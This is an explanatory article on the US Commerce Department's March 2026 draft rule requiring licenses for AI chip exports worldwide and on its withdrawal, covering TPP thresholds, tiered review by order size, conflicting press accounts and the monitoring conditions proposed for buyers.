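# The March 2026 US draft rule on worldwide licensing of AI chip exports, and its withdrawal

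## How does the United States control exports of AI chips?

On February 26, 2026, the US Department of Commerce sent a draft rule titled "AI Action Plan Implementation" to other federal agencies for review. The draft would have required companies to seek US permission for virtually all exports of AI accelerators, the processors used to train and run AI models, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). This would have widened the controls that the department had been building since October 2022. Commerce withdrew the draft on March 13.

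An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built to train and run AI models in data centers. The best-known ones come from two American companies, Nvidia and AMD. Most of an AI chip's work is multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a third, which a leading chip can do hundreds of trillions of times a second. Large models need more computation than one chip can supply, so developers link many chips into a cluster that works on one task. The cluster's size and speed limit how large a model its owner can train in a reasonable time and how many people can use the model.

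The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, treats these chips as strategic. In its rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS argued that AI models trained on advanced chips can help a state design and use weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance systems, and that China wanted the chips to overtake the US and allied militaries. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), it added cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation to these concerns.

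Export controls also have a commercial aim, which often weighs against restricting sales. Congress wrote into export control law that national security depends on American leadership in technology, and officials have used this to justify both withholding chips from rivals and keeping American firms selling. When BIS took comments on its first chip controls, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign suppliers, some of them Chinese, would fill the gap. The bureau answered that it shared the concern about controls that put only American products at a disadvantage. In January 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for BIS, defended sales of a powerful Nvidia chip to China by saying they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (BIS, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026).

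### Why US rules reach chips made abroad

The United States controls exports of AI chips under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act gives the president power over exports of sensitive technology and directs him to use it mainly through the Department of Commerce, according to the Government Accountability Office's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). Commerce keeps a list of controlled items and can require a license for exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers between parties within one foreign country.

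Most AI chips are made outside the United States. Nvidia designs its H100 in America, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures it, on a process that the University of Tübingen's *H100* page lists as 4N. The United States claims authority over such chips through the foreign direct product rule. Under Bureau of Industry and Security regulations, a chip made abroad is subject to US jurisdiction if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, if the factory that made it is such a product, or if any essential piece of equipment in that factory, including testing equipment, is such a product. US export controls can therefore apply to chips from a Taiwanese plant that depends on a machine derived from listed American technology, wherever those chips are sent.

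This rule covers most goods only when they go to certain destinations or buyers, but in early 2026 it covered AI chips worldwide. Exporters of covered chips still had to determine whether they needed a license for a particular chip, destination and buyer, and often they did not. Commerce could therefore have moved to worldwide licensing by adding to the list of destinations that required a license, without claiming authority over any more chips.

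### How the rules measure a chip

BIS decides which chips to control largely by a number called total processing performance, or TPP. The definition in the 2023 rule is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate for the multiply-and-add calculation described above, in trillions per second. The factor of 2 is there because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as two operations, so that 2 × MacTOPS is usually the figure already printed on a data sheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers that go into the multiplication. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the length makes the speeds comparable: 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give 4,800.

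For example, the University of Tübingen lists the most powerful version of the H100, the SXM, at 3,958 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips part of the calculation because many of the numbers are zero. BIS does not count this shortcut, which halves the speed to 1,979 trillion. Multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832, usually rounded to 15,800. The result is the same at 16 bits, because the chip is half as fast on numbers twice as long. At 64 bits, the precision that much scientific computing needs, the H100 performs 67 trillion operations a second, which would give a TPP of only 4,288, but BIS uses the highest result.

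A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls in the upper control category. The H100's TPP is more than three times that. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also falls in this category if its "performance density", or performance per square millimeter of silicon, is at least 5.92. This makes it harder to avoid the limit by selling several small chips in place of a big one. A second, lower category covers somewhat weaker data center chips.

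### Who needed a license in early 2026

A license is the government's permission for a particular export, re-export or transfer. A license exception lets any company that meets the stated conditions ship without applying for a license. In 2023, for instance, BIS created an exception called Notified Advanced Computing, which covers the weaker category of data center chips and powerful chips not designed or marketed for data centers.

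When a company does have to apply for a license, its chances depend largely on the review policy, which BIS announces in advance. Under a presumption of approval, BIS grants the license unless something about the deal is wrong. Under a presumption of denial, BIS will probably refuse, and few companies will base their business plans on getting an exception. Under case-by-case review, which falls between the two, officials weigh each application on its facts, so they have a great deal of discretion and the applicant has little certainty.

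In early 2026, Commerce enforced a license requirement on AI chip exports to a set of countries that BIS had defined in 2023. That year, BIS extended the requirement from China and Macau to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 in its regulations, except for countries that also appear in two groups of closer partners. Group D:5 contains the arms-embargoed countries, including China and Russia. BIS set a presumption of denial for D:5 and Macau, and a presumption of approval for the other destinations covered. Buyers in most of the world, including the main US allies, needed no license.

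The requirement also depends on where a company is headquartered. A data center in a country outside all three groups still needs a license for its chips if its owner, or the owner's ultimate parent company, is headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Without this provision, a Chinese firm could have avoided the controls by opening a foreign subsidiary.

On paper, the license requirement for the most powerful chips was worldwide, according to a correction notice in the Federal Register (2025). The requirement came from the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, but Commerce announced that May that it would not enforce the rule.

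### The January 2026 rule on China

Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to export the H100 and similar chips to China under a presumption of denial. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would let Nvidia sell its H200, which is related to the H100, and AMD sell its comparable MI325X to Chinese customers in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the government. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on January 15.

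The rule moved some chips to case-by-case review. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with its memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H100, with a bandwidth of 3,350 gigabytes a second, is well within both limits. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so a manufacturer cannot design a new chip just under the limits and export it to China under case-by-case review.

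Several of the conditions protect American customers. The exporter has to certify that sales to China will not delay any order from a buyer in the United States or take factory capacity from chips of the same or a more advanced kind meant for American users. Exports of a given chip to China and Macau, measured in TPP, also may not exceed half of what the company has shipped of that chip for use in the United States since sales there began. If Nvidia had delivered 100,000 H200s to American customers, it could send at most 50,000 to China.

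Applicants must also confirm that no military, intelligence or weapons program will use the chips, and must describe how the Chinese buyer secures its building and screens its customers. The screening matters because customers can rent a data center's computing power over the internet without ever handling a chip. BIS therefore asks for the names of remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. Buyers that rent out computing power may not share the weights of models trained on the chips (the numbers that make up a finished model) with users not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees. Finally, an independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test a sample from every shipment, on American soil, to check that the chips are no more powerful than the application states.

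The law firm Pillsbury points out that the new policy covers only exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to enter the country for testing before they can go to China. When they enter, they are subject to a 25 percent tariff, which the president imposed in the same week on a narrow range of chips with specifications around those of the H200 and the MI325X. Nearly every domestic use is exempt, so in practice the tariff applies to chips bound for China. Some commentators think the administration meant it as a way to collect its share of the sales.

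Shipments to China directly from another country still face a presumption of denial. So do exports to a Chinese company's operations outside China, Macau and the other arms-embargoed countries. As a result, a Chinese firm has a better chance of getting H200s for a data center in China than for one it owns in a third country.

When the draft appeared, it was unclear how much trade the change would allow. BIS expected only about 100 more license applications a year, though a single application can cover many chips. Pillsbury thought the conditions might be hard to meet, and John Moolenaar, the chair of the House of Representatives' committee on China, had already written to Commerce that a worldwide shortage of memory chips might be an obstacle. In early March, officials were discussing an additional limit of 75,000 H200s for each Chinese company, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Mulls Capping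 Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026). Policy on exports to China was therefore still unsettled when the administration began considering rules for other countries.

### How a federal rule comes into force

A federal rule starts as a draft inside an agency. If the rule counts as "significant" under Executive Order 12866, as the January rule on China did, the agency sends the draft to the White House budget office, which circulates it to other departments. They can object or ask for changes. The public does not normally see the text during this interagency review. After the review, the agency publishes the rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

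The legal effect of publishing a rule depends on the kind of rule. A proposed rule has no legal force. The agency invites comments, considers them and issues a final version later. An interim final rule binds companies first, often from the day of publication, while the agency collects comments and decides whether to amend it. A final rule completes the process, and the agency need not invite further comment.

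Most federal agencies must normally propose a rule before they can impose it. The 2018 act exempts export controls from this requirement, and BIS uses the exemption freely. It issued its 2022 and 2023 chip controls and its November 2026 rule as interim final rules, and its January 2026 rule on China as a final rule that took effect the day it was published. Companies have complained about this for years. BIS replied in its 2023 rule that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile the equipment and parts it wanted to keep from them. The argument is good when controls target an adversary, but it is weaker for a rule about sales to friendly countries, where stockpiling is less of a worry and the buyers' governments might reasonably expect to be heard.

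The exemption also made the review in early March 2026 more important, because Commerce could have published the draft as an interim final rule, and chipmakers and foreign governments might then have first read the text on the day it bound them. Until it is published, a draft doesn't change anyone's rights or duties. GAO applied a similar test when it held that draft guidance on which an agency was still seeking comments was not a rule, and a text still passing between departments is at an even earlier stage. Commerce remained free to rewrite or drop the draft, and Bloomberg Law warned from the start that either might happen.

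## Where did the draft come from, and how is its content known?

The draft was the replacement that Commerce had promised for the AI Diffusion Rule more than nine months earlier. Companies were due to start complying with most of that rule on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it would not enforce the rule, planned to publish a regulation rescinding it, and would issue a replacement "in the future". It argued that the rule would have burdened American companies with new requirements and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Kessler promised a "bold, inclusive strategy" of sharing American AI with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries. BIS did not say when it would issue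 the new rule or how the rule would work.

BIS released this announcement in two versions with different legal meanings. GAO noticed that the web page described the rescission as "announced" and the PDF described it as "initiated." Commerce told GAO in January 2026 that it had only begun the rescission, and that the AI Diffusion Rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until the rescission was complete. The replacement therefore had to repeal the old rule as well as set up a new system. GAO decided in May 2026 that the promise not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule counted as a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress before it could take effect. The planned rescission was not yet a final action that GAO could review.

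### From May 2025 to February 2026

Commerce's first known attempt at a new rule was much narrower than the 2026 draft. *US to restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia, Thailand* (2025), a Bloomberg story carried by Free Malaysia Today, reported in July 2025 that the department had drafted controls on AI chip shipments to those two countries to stop Chinese buyers from obtaining chips through intermediaries there. Officials planned to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule at the same time and keep the existing restrictions on China and more than 40 other countries. Companies headquartered in the United States and a few dozen friendly countries could have kept shipping to Malaysia and Thailand without a license for a few months. Other exemptions would have protected the supply chain, since many semiconductor companies package their chips in Southeast Asian factories.

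Bloomberg's sources said this was far from a comprehensive replacement. It left open what security conditions overseas data centers using American chips should meet, a question that mattered most for the Middle East. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had partly answered it in June, when he told Congress that allies could buy AI chips if approved American companies ran both the data center and the cloud service connected to it. The 2026 draft reportedly relied more on promises from the buyer and the buyer's government.

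When Commerce dropped the plan for Malaysia and Thailand, it also lost the chance to repeal the old rule quickly. Some of the administration's supporters wanted Commerce to move quickly. In a letter to Lutnick that July, Representative Mark Alford (2025) praised the decision to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and argued that a quick replacement would give American companies a stable environment to compete in.

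The next sign of the replacement came in the Spring 2025 regulatory agenda, part of a twice-yearly list of rules federal agencies plan to write. The agenda contained more than 20 new BIS rulemakings, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025), published in early September. At least two entries dealt with exports of AI technology to friendly countries.

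In one entry, BIS wrote that it intended to rescind "portions" of the AI Diffusion Rule and issue a new rule with a "more streamlined framework" for the secure use of American AI technology abroad. The other entry was titled "Framework for Secure Sharing of Advanced AI Technology with Trusted U.S. Partners Worldwide". The law firm Baker Botts treated this second entry as the replacement. In *Spring 2025 Unified Agenda Outlines New AI Export Control Framework*, the firm guessed that the trusted partners would include Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United Kingdom. BIS had listed the second entry as a proposed rule and planned to publish the proposal in August 2025, but missed that date. The text it sent out for review in February 2026 belonged to the first entry.

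By then the U.S. Department of Commerce had renamed the first entry. Its plan for fiscal year 2026, the *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities*, called the entry "Implementation of the AI Action Plan Through Export Controls", after the AI strategy that the White House had published in July 2025. The plan listed it first among the three BIS rules that Commerce considered most important for the year, ahead of rules on copper tariffs and drones. Commerce now intended to "formally rescind" the AI Diffusion Rule, with no mention of "portions", and to set up a "new, streamlined framework" in the same document.

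The rulemaking number confirms that these were all stages of one project, because a federal rulemaking keeps its number when its title changes. The number in the 2026 plan, 0694-AJ90, is the one under which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) published the AI Diffusion Rule. When the White House budget office received "AI Action Plan Implementation" on February 26, 2026, Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows federal rulemaking, identified it as a continuation of the Biden-era rulemaking under a new title (*BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB*, 2026). The draft would therefore also have repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which remained in the regulations when Commerce withdrew the draft.

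The kind of rule the draft would have become is less clear. Commerce's plan described an interim final rule, but Chemical Facility Security News reported that the budget office had received a final rule. Companies could have expected a request for comments only if it was an interim final rule.

### How finished was the draft?

The office that runs interagency reviews listed the draft on its website as "pending review", Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters. On March 5, Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* gave more detail, citing an unnamed source familiar with the matter. The draft was 129 pages and BIS's sixth version. It had already left the Commerce Department, a step that requires Lutnick's signature. The budget office had until March 12 to return the review results.

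Another administration official played down the draft to Axios, calling it a "very, very early set of ideas". That description is hard to reconcile with a sixth version that had passed the point where the secretary must sign. The official may have meant that other departments had not yet agreed to the draft, which was true. A White House official also told Axios that it did not reflect the president's policy. Still, Commerce had evidently finished a text that it was willing to show the rest of the government.

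### What reporters had seen

Commerce did not publish the draft, so almost everything known about its content comes from the press. Bloomberg first reported the draft on March 5. Both Bloomberg and the Financial Times relied on unnamed people, while Reuters had a document. Axios spoke to officials and an industry source, who said more about the draft's progress and the dispute over it than about its terms.

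A document is usually better evidence than a person's memory of one, and it lets a reporter check what is missing as well as what is there. Reuters could report, for example, that the draft did not cover exports of model weights. But readers still depend on the reporters' summary, and Reuters did not say which of the six versions it had seen or whether it had all 129 pages. Its coverage became more specific during the day. *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*, the first short report by Alper and Nellis, mentioned conditions on "large numbers of chips", and their longer version put the threshold at 200,000.

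Reuters and Bloomberg Law agree on the main points. Reuters reported that the draft would reach US allies and that even small installations could need a license, which fits the worldwide requirement that Bloomberg Law described. Both reported that the conditions would become stricter as orders grew, and that investment in the United States would be a factor for the very largest. These points are fairly secure because Bloomberg relied on sources and Reuters on a document, though both may go back to the same text.

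### What Commerce confirmed

Commerce responded on March 5 with a post on X, which Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* quoted at length. The department said it would not return to the AI Diffusion Rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". It said it had successfully advanced exports through its "historic Middle East agreements", the deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It added that there were "ongoing internal government discussions about formalizing that approach".

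In the post, Commerce confirmed that the administration was discussing new export rules and said it wanted to model them on the Gulf deals. In the passages the press quoted, the department did not mention worldwide licensing, the size thresholds or inspections. Its denial was also compatible with a new rule that required licenses for every country but differed from the Biden rule in most other ways. People familiar with the draft later told Freifeld that it, too, seemed quite burdensome.

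Tom's Hardware wrote that officials had confirmed a plan to make buyers of large quantities of AI chips invest in American AI infrastructure. The passages quoted from the post do not mention investment. The inference is reasonable, since Saudi Arabia and the Emirates had both agreed to invest in the United States, but Commerce did not confirm that the draft contained such a condition.

### Where the accounts differ

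Reuters and Bloomberg disagree on two important points about what a buyer or its government would have had to promise. Government-to-government assurances are security commitments that the buyer's government makes to Washington, in addition to anything the buyer promises.

| Point | Alper and Nellis, for Reuters | Bloomberg |
|---|---|---|
| Orders that require government-to-government assurances | Already for orders of up to 100,000 chips | Only above 200,000 chips |
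| What the largest buyers owe | Investment in US AI data centers or security guarantees | Both investment and security guarantees |

The first difference would have mattered to more buyers. On Reuters' account, a European cloud company that wanted 50,000 chips would have needed its government to make commitments to Washington first, while on Bloomberg's account it could have dealt with the US authorities without them. Tom's Hardware, like Bloomberg, placed talks between governments only in the top tier. Reuters is probably the better guide here, because it attributed the 100,000 figure directly to the document and gave a separate condition, visits by US export control officials, for installations of up to 200,000. But both accounts could be accurate if Bloomberg's sources were describing a different version of the draft.

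On the second difference, the evidence leans towards Bloomberg. Reuters used the word "or" in all three of its stories, so it was probably not a slip. But taken literally, its account means that a buyer of 200,000 chips could have met the extra condition for its size by offering security guarantees. That might have added little, because a buyer of 50,000 would already have needed security assurances from its government. The provision makes more sense if the guarantees for the largest buyers were stricter, or if those buyers also had to invest. The Gulf deals also suggest that both conditions applied. Reuters reported that Saudi Arabia had agreed to invest in the United States and also had to give government assurances to get advanced chips. This evidence is indirect, though, and the draft may have let officials choose between the two conditions in each case.

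The accounts of the smallest orders also differ, though perhaps only in wording. Reuters described an exemption for installations of fewer than 1,000 chips if the exporter monitored them and the buyer accepted software to stop them from joining a larger cluster. Tom's Hardware described a faster approval process for shipments of up to 1,000 chips. An exemption would spare the exporter a license application, while a faster process would only shorten the wait. Tom's Hardware also counted in GB300s, a recent Nvidia chip, but Reuters did not name a model, so its figures alone do not show how much computing power a buyer could have acquired before the stricter conditions applied.

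## How would the size of an order have set the review?

Under the draft, the number of chips a buyer wanted would have determined how closely US officials examined the sale and who had to make promises. Bloomberg reported that the requirements changed at 1,000 and at 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Reuters reported another level with an upper limit of 100,000. The press described each level only briefly, so the sequence of levels is clearer than the procedure at each one.

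### The reported levels

Orders of up to 1,000 GB300s would have faced a fairly simple review with some chance of an exemption, according to Bloomberg. The exemption Alper and Nellis described was conditional, so a university that wanted 50 chips might still have had to apply for a license.

Bloomberg reported that, for larger clusters, companies would have needed preclearance from the US government before they could apply for a license. The government could also have asked the buyer to admit inspectors and to disclose its business model, which would have shown whether it rented computing power to others. Bloomberg described disclosure and inspections only as possibilities. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* presents them as firm requirements for medium-sized installations, but it was retelling earlier reports.

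It is unclear how long preclearance would have taken, or whether it would have committed officials to granting the license afterwards. The review policy is also unknown and may have mattered more than the number of steps. Under a presumption of approval, preclearance would mainly have delayed the buyer, whereas case-by-case review would have let officials stop a sale at either the preclearance or the license stage.

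Reuters reported that orders of up to 100,000 chips would have required government-to-government assurances. Read literally, that covers much the same orders as the preclearance Bloomberg reported, so a company that wanted 5,000 chips might have needed both. A small company might have found it harder to persuade its own government to negotiate with Washington than to fill in the license application.

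The US had already required such assurances from Saudi Arabia, a mid-sized buyer. In November 2025 the Commerce Department announced that Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, far below 100,000. This precedent makes Reuters' account of this level more plausible.

Reuters reported that installations of up to 200,000 chips could "also" have required visits from US export control officials. The word "also" suggests that the conditions were cumulative, so that a buyer of 150,000 chips would have needed government assurances as well.

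The top level of review would have applied when one company owned more than 200,000 GB300s in one country. Bloomberg reported that the host government would then have had to take part. Tom's Hardware expected direct negotiations with Washington over national security assurances and investment in American AI infrastructure.

### One GPU or two?

The name "GB300" can mean either a single graphics processor (GPU) or a module containing two. Nvidia uses GB names for modules that it calls superchips. Its documentation describes the older GB200 Superchip as two GPUs connected to one ordinary processor, and its technical account of Blackwell Ultra, the GPU inside the GB300, describes the newer module the same way. If the draft counted modules, each threshold would have allowed twice as many GPUs as it would if the draft counted GPUs individually.

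Companies usually count GPUs. Nscale (2025), a British cloud company, announced that it would install about 104,000 "GB300 GPUs" for Microsoft at a Texas campus of roughly 240 megawatts, or about 2.3 kilowatts per GPU. If Nscale had meant two-GPU modules, each GPU would have had only 1.15 kilowatts, less than the 1.4 kilowatts that a Blackwell Ultra can draw by itself. Tom's Hardware also gave the draft's thresholds in "GB300 GPUs". One GB300 in the press reports is therefore almost certainly one GPU, although the draft may have defined its unit differently.

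### How much computing power the thresholds allowed

Nvidia rates one Blackwell Ultra at 15,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, without sparsity. The specifications of the GB300 NVL72, a rack that holds 72 of these GPUs, confirm the figure: Nvidia lists 1,080,000 trillion operations a second for the whole rack, or 15,000 for each GPU. Multiplying by the bit length gives

15,000 × 4 = 60,000 TPP.

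The GPU performs 5,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives 40,000. The 4-bit result counts because it is higher. It is nearly three times the limit for case-by-case review of sales to China.

The H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so one GB300 equals about 3.8 H100s by the official measure. This exaggerates the difference for training. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, noted in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) that most training probably did not yet use 4-bit numbers, which save time but cause more errors. At 8 bits, a GB300 equals about 2.5 H100s.

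ServerSimply's *Inside Supermicro GB300 NVL72*, a hardware vendor's summary, gives the power use of a full rack as 132 to 140 kilowatts, or 1.8 to 1.9 kilowatts per GPU. The capacity of a whole site is higher per GPU, and works out at 2.3 kilowatts for Nscale's Texas campus and 2.2 for its planned site at Loughton, in England. The table uses the figures for these two sites.

| GB300s | TPP | H100 equivalents by TPP | H100 equivalents at 8 bits | Site power |
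|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60 million | 3,800 | 2,500 | 2.2–2.3 MW |
| 100,000 | 6 billion | 379,000 | 253,000 | 220–230 MW |
| 200,000 | 12 billion | 758,000 | 505,000 | 435–460 MW |

The lowest level thus covered a fairly large amount of computing power. A thousand GB300s fill about 14 racks and have more than twice the TPP of 1,700 H100s, the number that a company in a middle-tier country could import without a license under the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Tom's Hardware.

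The upper thresholds were very high by the standards of 2025. IFP reported that in June 2025 Colossus, the chip fleet of Elon Musk's xAI, had 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200s. The H200 has the same logic chip as the H100, and a GB200 GPU has a TPP of 40,000, so the fleet's total TPP was about 4.4 billion, equal to some 73,000 GB300s. A foreign copy of Colossus, one of the largest American installations, would therefore have stayed below the 100,000 threshold. Measured at 8 bits, the fleet would equal 109,000 GB300s and exceed the threshold.

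### Where real projects would have fallen

Nscale's contract with Microsoft, signed in October 2025, covers about 200,000 GB300s and looks at first like a case for the top level. But the chips are going to four countries:

| Site | GB300s | Level by site |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, United States | 104,000 | None, because the chips are not exported to a foreign site |
| Narvik, Norway | 52,000 | Up to 100,000 |
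| Loughton, United Kingdom | 23,000 | Up to 100,000 |
| Sines, Portugal | 12,600 | Up to 100,000 |

The three European sites would hold a combined 87,600 chips, which is still below 100,000. The contract, which Nscale described as one of the largest AI infrastructure contracts ever signed, would therefore have avoided the negotiations with host governments required at the top level.

The draft would still have changed a lot for Nscale, because sales to these three US allies needed no license in early 2026. Under the draft, the 12,600 chips for Portugal would have needed preclearance, a license and, according to Reuters, assurances from a government. It is unclear which government, since Nscale has its headquarters in London and the chips would be in Portugal. Nscale planned to start delivering them in the first quarter of 2026, while agencies were reviewing the draft. It is not known whether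 the rule would have exempted orders already signed.

Projects that governments promote as sovereign computing, meaning capacity under national control or at least within the country, would mostly have fallen in the same range. Humain's 35,000 chips are one example. Another is Stargate UK, which OpenAI planned with Nscale and Nvidia to run its models in the UK. It was to start with 8,000 GPUs and could grow to about 31,000. If these were GB300s, both stages would have been too large for the simple review but well below 100,000.

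To reach the top level, a buyer would have needed more than 400 megawatts at one site or across several sites in one country. Nscale, for example, wrote that its Texas campus could grow to 700 megawatts, enough for about 300,000 GB300s. A foreign campus of that size with a single owner would have been well over the threshold. At the start of 2026, the new burden would have fallen mainly on the middle levels, where press accounts differ most on what buyers would have had to do.

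### Shipments, sites or owners?

Press reports used different units for the number of chips. Bloomberg referred to shipments at the lowest level and to chips owned by one company in one country at the highest. Reuters referred to "installations" for the exemption and the visits, but to "foreign firms" for the government assurances. Its opening sentence described "foreign nations" investing or giving guarantees in return for 200,000 chips or more, which could mean a national total. Reporters may have used these words loosely, or the draft may have used a different unit at each level.

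Whether chips were counted by site or by owner would have mattered for any company with more than one data center. Suppose a company has 60,000 GB300s at each of four sites in one country. Each site falls under 100,000, but if chips are counted by owner, the company has 240,000 and the host government has to negotiate.

It can be hard to determine who owns the chips. Nscale is supplying the chips at Narvik through a joint venture with the Norwegian company Aker, and officials could have assigned them to the venture, to one of its parents or to both. Microsoft will use the computing power at all four sites, but a count by owner would not necessarily attribute the chips to Microsoft. A customer could rent 150,000 GB300s from each of two companies in the same country, for a total of 300,000, without either owner passing 200,000.

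Each unit also gives companies a different way to split an order. If officials counted by shipment, Nscale could have sent its 12,600 chips to Portugal in 13 lots of under 1,000. If they counted by site, a company could put up several smaller buildings. If they counted by owner, it could set up subsidiaries, unless officials added up everything under the same parent. BIS had a model for this, because it already looked to the ultimate parent company when it applied its controls on Chinese firms abroad. Even with a count by parent, a company could split its chips across national borders, for example by owning 150,000 in each of two neighboring countries and connecting the sites by cable.

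The software that kept exempt chips out of larger clusters would have been a partial safeguard by making split orders much less useful for training a large model. It would have done less to stop a company from serving a finished model to users, because separate groups of chips can each run a copy. Nvidia says one Blackwell Ultra has enough memory for a model with more than 300 billion parameters. Thirteen unconnected lots could therefore serve users almost as well as one big cluster.

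Commerce had dealt with order splitting before. One license exception in the AI Diffusion Rule limited the total TPP that each final recipient could receive in a calendar year, according to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra. Splitting an order into monthly deliveries would not have let a recipient receive more under the exception that year. Recipients also had to certify that they met the terms and notify BIS when they reached the maximum.

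BIS chose yet another unit in November 2026, when it restricted data centers that serve companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. The rule applies above 12 million TPP, either at one data center or across "linked data centers", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Sites count as linked if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This closes the gap left by simply counting buildings. Renting from a data center does not avoid the rule either, because the rule is based on the computing power provided to certain customers. The known accounts of the March draft contain no comparable definition of linked sites.

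### When faster chips arrive

A threshold in GB300s also leaves open how to count other chips. AMD's MI325X has roughly a third of the GB300's TPP, so a limit of 1,000 chips of any kind would have allowed AMD's customers far less computing power than Nvidia's customers. Officials could have avoided this by converting each order into GB300 equivalents, as Commerce did when it approved the sales to Humain. TPP was the obvious measure for the conversion. Applicants had to state the combined TPP of all the AI chips on each license application under the export regulations as of August 2026, which CustomsMobile reproduces.

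A limit fixed in chips would have permitted more computing power with each new generation, while a limit fixed in TPP would have permitted fewer chips. TPP per chip rose 3.8-fold from the H100, released in 2022, to the GB300, released in 2025. If it rose by as much again, 12 billion TPP would correspond to about 53,000 chips rather than 200,000, and the simple review would end at about 264 chips, less than four of today's racks.

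This was already a practical problem in March 2026. Nvidia's *Blackwell Ultra* page lists a detailed presentation of the company's next platform, Vera Rubin, dated January 5, two months before the press reported the draft. IFP noted that Nvidia had gone from releasing a new generation every two or three years to releasing about one a year. The GB300 might therefore have become an outdated yardstick within months of the rule taking effect.

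The number of GPUs in a rack depends on what the manufacturer counts as a GPU. Each Blackwell Ultra consists of two pieces of silicon, or dies, that work as one processor, and Nvidia counted the pair as one GPU when it named the NVL72 rack. A comparison by Andy Sun lists a Rubin rack as the NVL144, after its 144 dies. A manufacturer could double a rack's GPU count without adding any silicon by counting each die as a GPU.

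TPP avoids that problem but depends on number formats. According to Nvidia's comparison, the original Blackwell and the Blackwell Ultra are equally fast at 8 bits. Nvidia raised only the 4-bit speed, from 10,000 to 15,000 trillion operations a second, which lifted the TPP from 40,000 to 60,000. Under a limit of 12 billion TPP, a company could therefore own 300,000 of the older GPUs but only 200,000 of the newer ones. For training at 8 bits, the 300,000 older GPUs would have 50% more computing power.

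## What monitoring would buyers have had to accept?

Alper and Nellis reported that, under the draft, buyers installing fewer than 1,000 chips could have avoided a license only by accepting monitoring by the exporter and software that kept the chips out of larger clusters. US officials could have visited larger installations.

Reuters did not report how the software would have worked, or what the exporter would have monitored and for how long. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), a commentary from Shanghai, inferred some of these details from existing US rules and bills. The analysts expected the exemption to be a license exception, open only to buyers that had passed checks on their owners, funding and pre-October 2022 business record.

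| Condition | Reported of the draft | Inferred by Fudan University |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of small installations | The exporter monitors the chips | Tracking of location and use for as long as the chips last |
| Linking | Software keeps the chips out of a cluster | Nothing further |
| Disclosure by larger buyers | Possibly the business model | Also the customers who rent computing power, and the design of the AI model |
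| Visits | Possible for installations of up to 200,000 chips | Officials inspect the servers and read operating logs |

BIS already asked for the names of certain remote users when a company applied to sell chips to China, so asking other buyers a similar question would have been unsurprising. The guess that buyers would have had to disclose model designs is more speculative, since Bloomberg reported only disclosure of the business model.

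The analysts also pointed to an existing US rule, General Prohibition 10, which forbids anyone who knows of an export violation from dealing further with the item. If a small buyer moved its chips without permission, a company that knew about the move and kept servicing the chips could also face penalties.

### Why links between chips matter

Inside a GB300 rack, Nvidia's NVLink system connects 72 GPUs so closely that they can work almost like one large processor. Network cards and cables connect the rack to other racks. Nvidia lists each GPU's bandwidth as 1,800 gigabytes a second over NVLink and 200 gigabytes a second over the network, counting both directions in each case, so the links inside a rack are nine times as fast.

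Training a large model requires fast links between chips because they must exchange results throughout the process. In a common arrangement, groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and work through different data. After every step, the groups combine their corrections to the model's weights before continuing. For a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, one set of corrections is 200 gigabytes. A GB300's network connection can send that in 2 seconds, while an ordinary 10-gigabit connection needs 160 seconds. Over 100,000 steps, the transfers would take a little over 2 days on the fast connection and about 185 days on the slow one. Real systems split the traffic over many links and calculate while they transfer, so the waits are shorter, but the slower network is still a serious handicap.

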